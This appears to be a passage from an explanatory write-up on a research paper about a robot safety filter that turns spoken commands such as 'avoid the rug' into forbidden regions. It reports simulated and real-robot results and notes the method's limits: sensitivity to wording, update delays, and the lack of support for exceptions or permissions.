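$$\hat{\mathcal F}_{t+1}=\hat{\mathcal F}_t\cup\operatorname{proj}(B)$$

The detector keeps earlier commands, so a rug that comes into view minutes after the person mentioned it can still become off-limits. The filter then recomputes the states from which the robot could no longer avoid the region. It starts from its previous answer, which is faster than starting from scratch because most of the floor hasn't changed.

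Santos and colleagues also gave the detected regions to an ordinary planner that adds a high penalty for entering them. In a simulated home gym, this planner ran into an obstacle. In a simulated hallway, it slowed down in front of the rug, found no other route and drove over it. With the filter added, the robot stayed off both the mat and the rug and reached its goal. The person's words and the detector were the same with and without the filter, so the difference came from how the robot enforced the rule. The paper gives only one outcome per method and scene, so it shows that the filter can work but not how reliably.

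When a real robot was told to avoid an area surrounded by caution tape, the filter also kept it out. The trip took 26 seconds, compared with 18 for a planner that had no information about the tape and drove the robot through it.

The wording of the command determined how much of the room became forbidden. When the command named the "floormat and weights", the inferred region was 0.83 times the true size. When it named the "exercise station", the region was 4.04 times the true size and covered most of the room. An outline drawn on the floor or on a camera image would avoid this ambiguity, but it couldn't mark a rug that the robot hasn't seen yet.

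The timing of the command also matters. In one test, updating the filter took three seconds. The robot avoided the mat when the command came 6 or 9 seconds into the run, but 12 seconds was too late, and the filter could only get the robot off the mat as quickly as possible.

The system also uses only part of each command. The detector looks for the objects described, and the software treats whatever the detector finds as forbidden. The prohibition therefore comes from the software, much as in *AnySafe*, and the word "don't" is not used in the formula. An exception introduced by "unless" would have no effect or would add another forbidden object. The formula also only enlarges the failure set, so if the person later said "you can drive over the rug now", the software would probably mark the rug as forbidden again.
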